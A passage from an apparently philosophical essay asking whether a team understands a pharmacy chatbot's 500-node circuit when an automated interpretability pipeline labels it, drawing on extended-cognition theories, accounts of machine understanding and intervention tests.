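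Koskinen gives a reason not to close the gap by counting the pipeline as another colleague. Scientists can responsibly depend on work they can't check because their colleagues are answerable for it, and on an instrument because somebody understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Nobody can understand and take responsibility for an opaque AI system in this way. This argument is about trust, so it doesn't show that the team fails to understand the circuit, but it does show that adding the pipeline changes what kind of group the team is.

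In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. Their best-known example is a man with memory loss who relies on his notebook as other people rely on memory. Humphreys similarly holds that scientific instruments and computers extend human abilities, though he also thinks computational science pushes people away from the centre of the search for knowledge.

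If the team and the pipeline form one system, it has information about every node. Someone can ask about node 312 and immediately get its inputs, effects and label. Whether this is enough depends on how closely the team and the pipeline have to be connected. Koskinen writes that Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human part of such a system to be able to monitor the instrument, while Clark doesn't require continual monitoring. Ronald Giere accepts that people and instruments, such as the Hubble telescope and its operators, perform cognitive tasks together, but denies that the combination is an agent, because he thinks only people can take responsibility.

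The pharmacy team doesn't meet Palermos and Pritchard's standard for most of the circuit. It would notice if a prediction based on the summary failed, but it wouldn't know which of the 500 nodes the pipeline had got wrong. Clark's standard is easier to meet, perhaps too easy, since a person with a good encyclopedia doesn't understand everything in it.

A better test is whether the team can use the pipeline to work out something that neither could supply alone. For example, the pharmacist might suspect that customers who mention a doctor's orders also get bad advice, and the engineer might use the pipeline to check whether the same groups are involved. The team would then be reasoning with the pipeline. If the team only forwarded questions and passed on the answers, it would be hard to believe that it understood all 500 nodes.

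### Whether the explaining system understands

The pipeline itself is an obvious candidate, because it processes every node. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines a deliberately thin kind of understanding that machines could have. A system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, is connected to the target by stable principles, and supports reliable predictions. Memorised answers don't count as understanding, and understanding comes in degrees.

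Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet this standard but that their understanding is "fractured". Much of their competence comes from loosely unified fragments that are reliable in a limited area, and the systems' internal terms don't match the natural variables of the target. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment. One would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this lets them understand the world.

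The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model can form concepts, connect them into facts, and sometimes replace many memorised facts with a principle that unifies them. One such concept is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. They add that such understanding remains very different from human understanding, partly because models use parallel mechanisms.

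Understanding the pharmacy circuit in the third and most demanding way would require a model to grasp how the 500 nodes work together. No model in ADAG could do this, because its language models describe, score and label one group at a time, and none reads the finished circuit. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives a single model descriptions of many features but not of how they influence one another. Khan and colleagues' agent is a better candidate because it describes how information flows through the whole circuit.

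Even a correct account of a circuit doesn't show that the explaining model has the right internal model of it. Claude Opus 4.1 could describe the indirect-object circuit without running any experiment, which shows only that it had memorised published results. Researchers could test the explaining model on unpublished circuits or look inside it, though looking inside it would probably require another pipeline.

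### Taking a second system's word

The pharmacy team doesn't have to trust the pipeline, because the labels imply predictions that anyone can test on the chatbot. This answers the objection that the team didn't understand its chatbot and now relies on another system it doesn't understand either. Such tests also stop the regress in which each opaque tool needs another opaque tool to explain it.

The pill experiment supports this reply, because a simple intervention showed that two labels were misleading. Without this test, a team that trusted the label "medication safety deflection" might have tried to strengthen the group whose removal stopped the harmful advice.

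Successful predictions about the groups give the team good reason to believe the summary, but much less reason to believe any particular claim about a node. The dozen groups form 66 pairs, so the team could plausibly test how each pair interacts, whereas the 500 nodes form 124,750 pairs.

A team can also repair a model without understanding it. With 20 groups, it could switch off each one in turn and keep the change that worked best, without reading any labels. On the pill prompt, this would have found two groups whose removal stopped all the harmful replies. Arora and colleagues report these interventions for only one prompt, so their results don't show whether either change would work on other prompts or damage other answers. The pharmacy team's prediction about hurried customers is better evidence of understanding than its repair, because the team couldn't have learned which customers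 were at risk by trial and error with the groups.

### Features that only an AI could interpret

Ameisen and colleagues write that features must be interpretable to people to be useful, but add in a parenthetical aside that perhaps in future "it will suffice for them to be AI-interpretable". Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that "superhuman" automated methods may be one way to distinguish features in areas less tidy than arithmetic, where a model may have dozens of slightly different features for refusing a request.

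Whether AI-interpretable features would be enough depends on what people want from them. They could be enough for finding and repairing faults, as long as people can judge the result. The pharmacy needs to know that the chatbot has stopped recommending double doses and still answers other questions properly, and it can check this without understanding any of the features.

A formal description of a network would not be enough for people to understand it, because something would still have to translate the description. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers would need language models to do this, even after completely reverse-engineering the network.

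Much could be lost in translating features into labels. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that, on arithmetic, its pipeline produced labels too coarse to capture the structure that earlier studies had found. This loss could be detected because the structure was already known, but nobody knows the structure for refusal. One could still measure the loss indirectly by asking an AI system to predict the network's behaviour first from the features and then from the labels alone. If its predictions were much worse with the labels, people who read only the labels would be missing information that the AI system could use.
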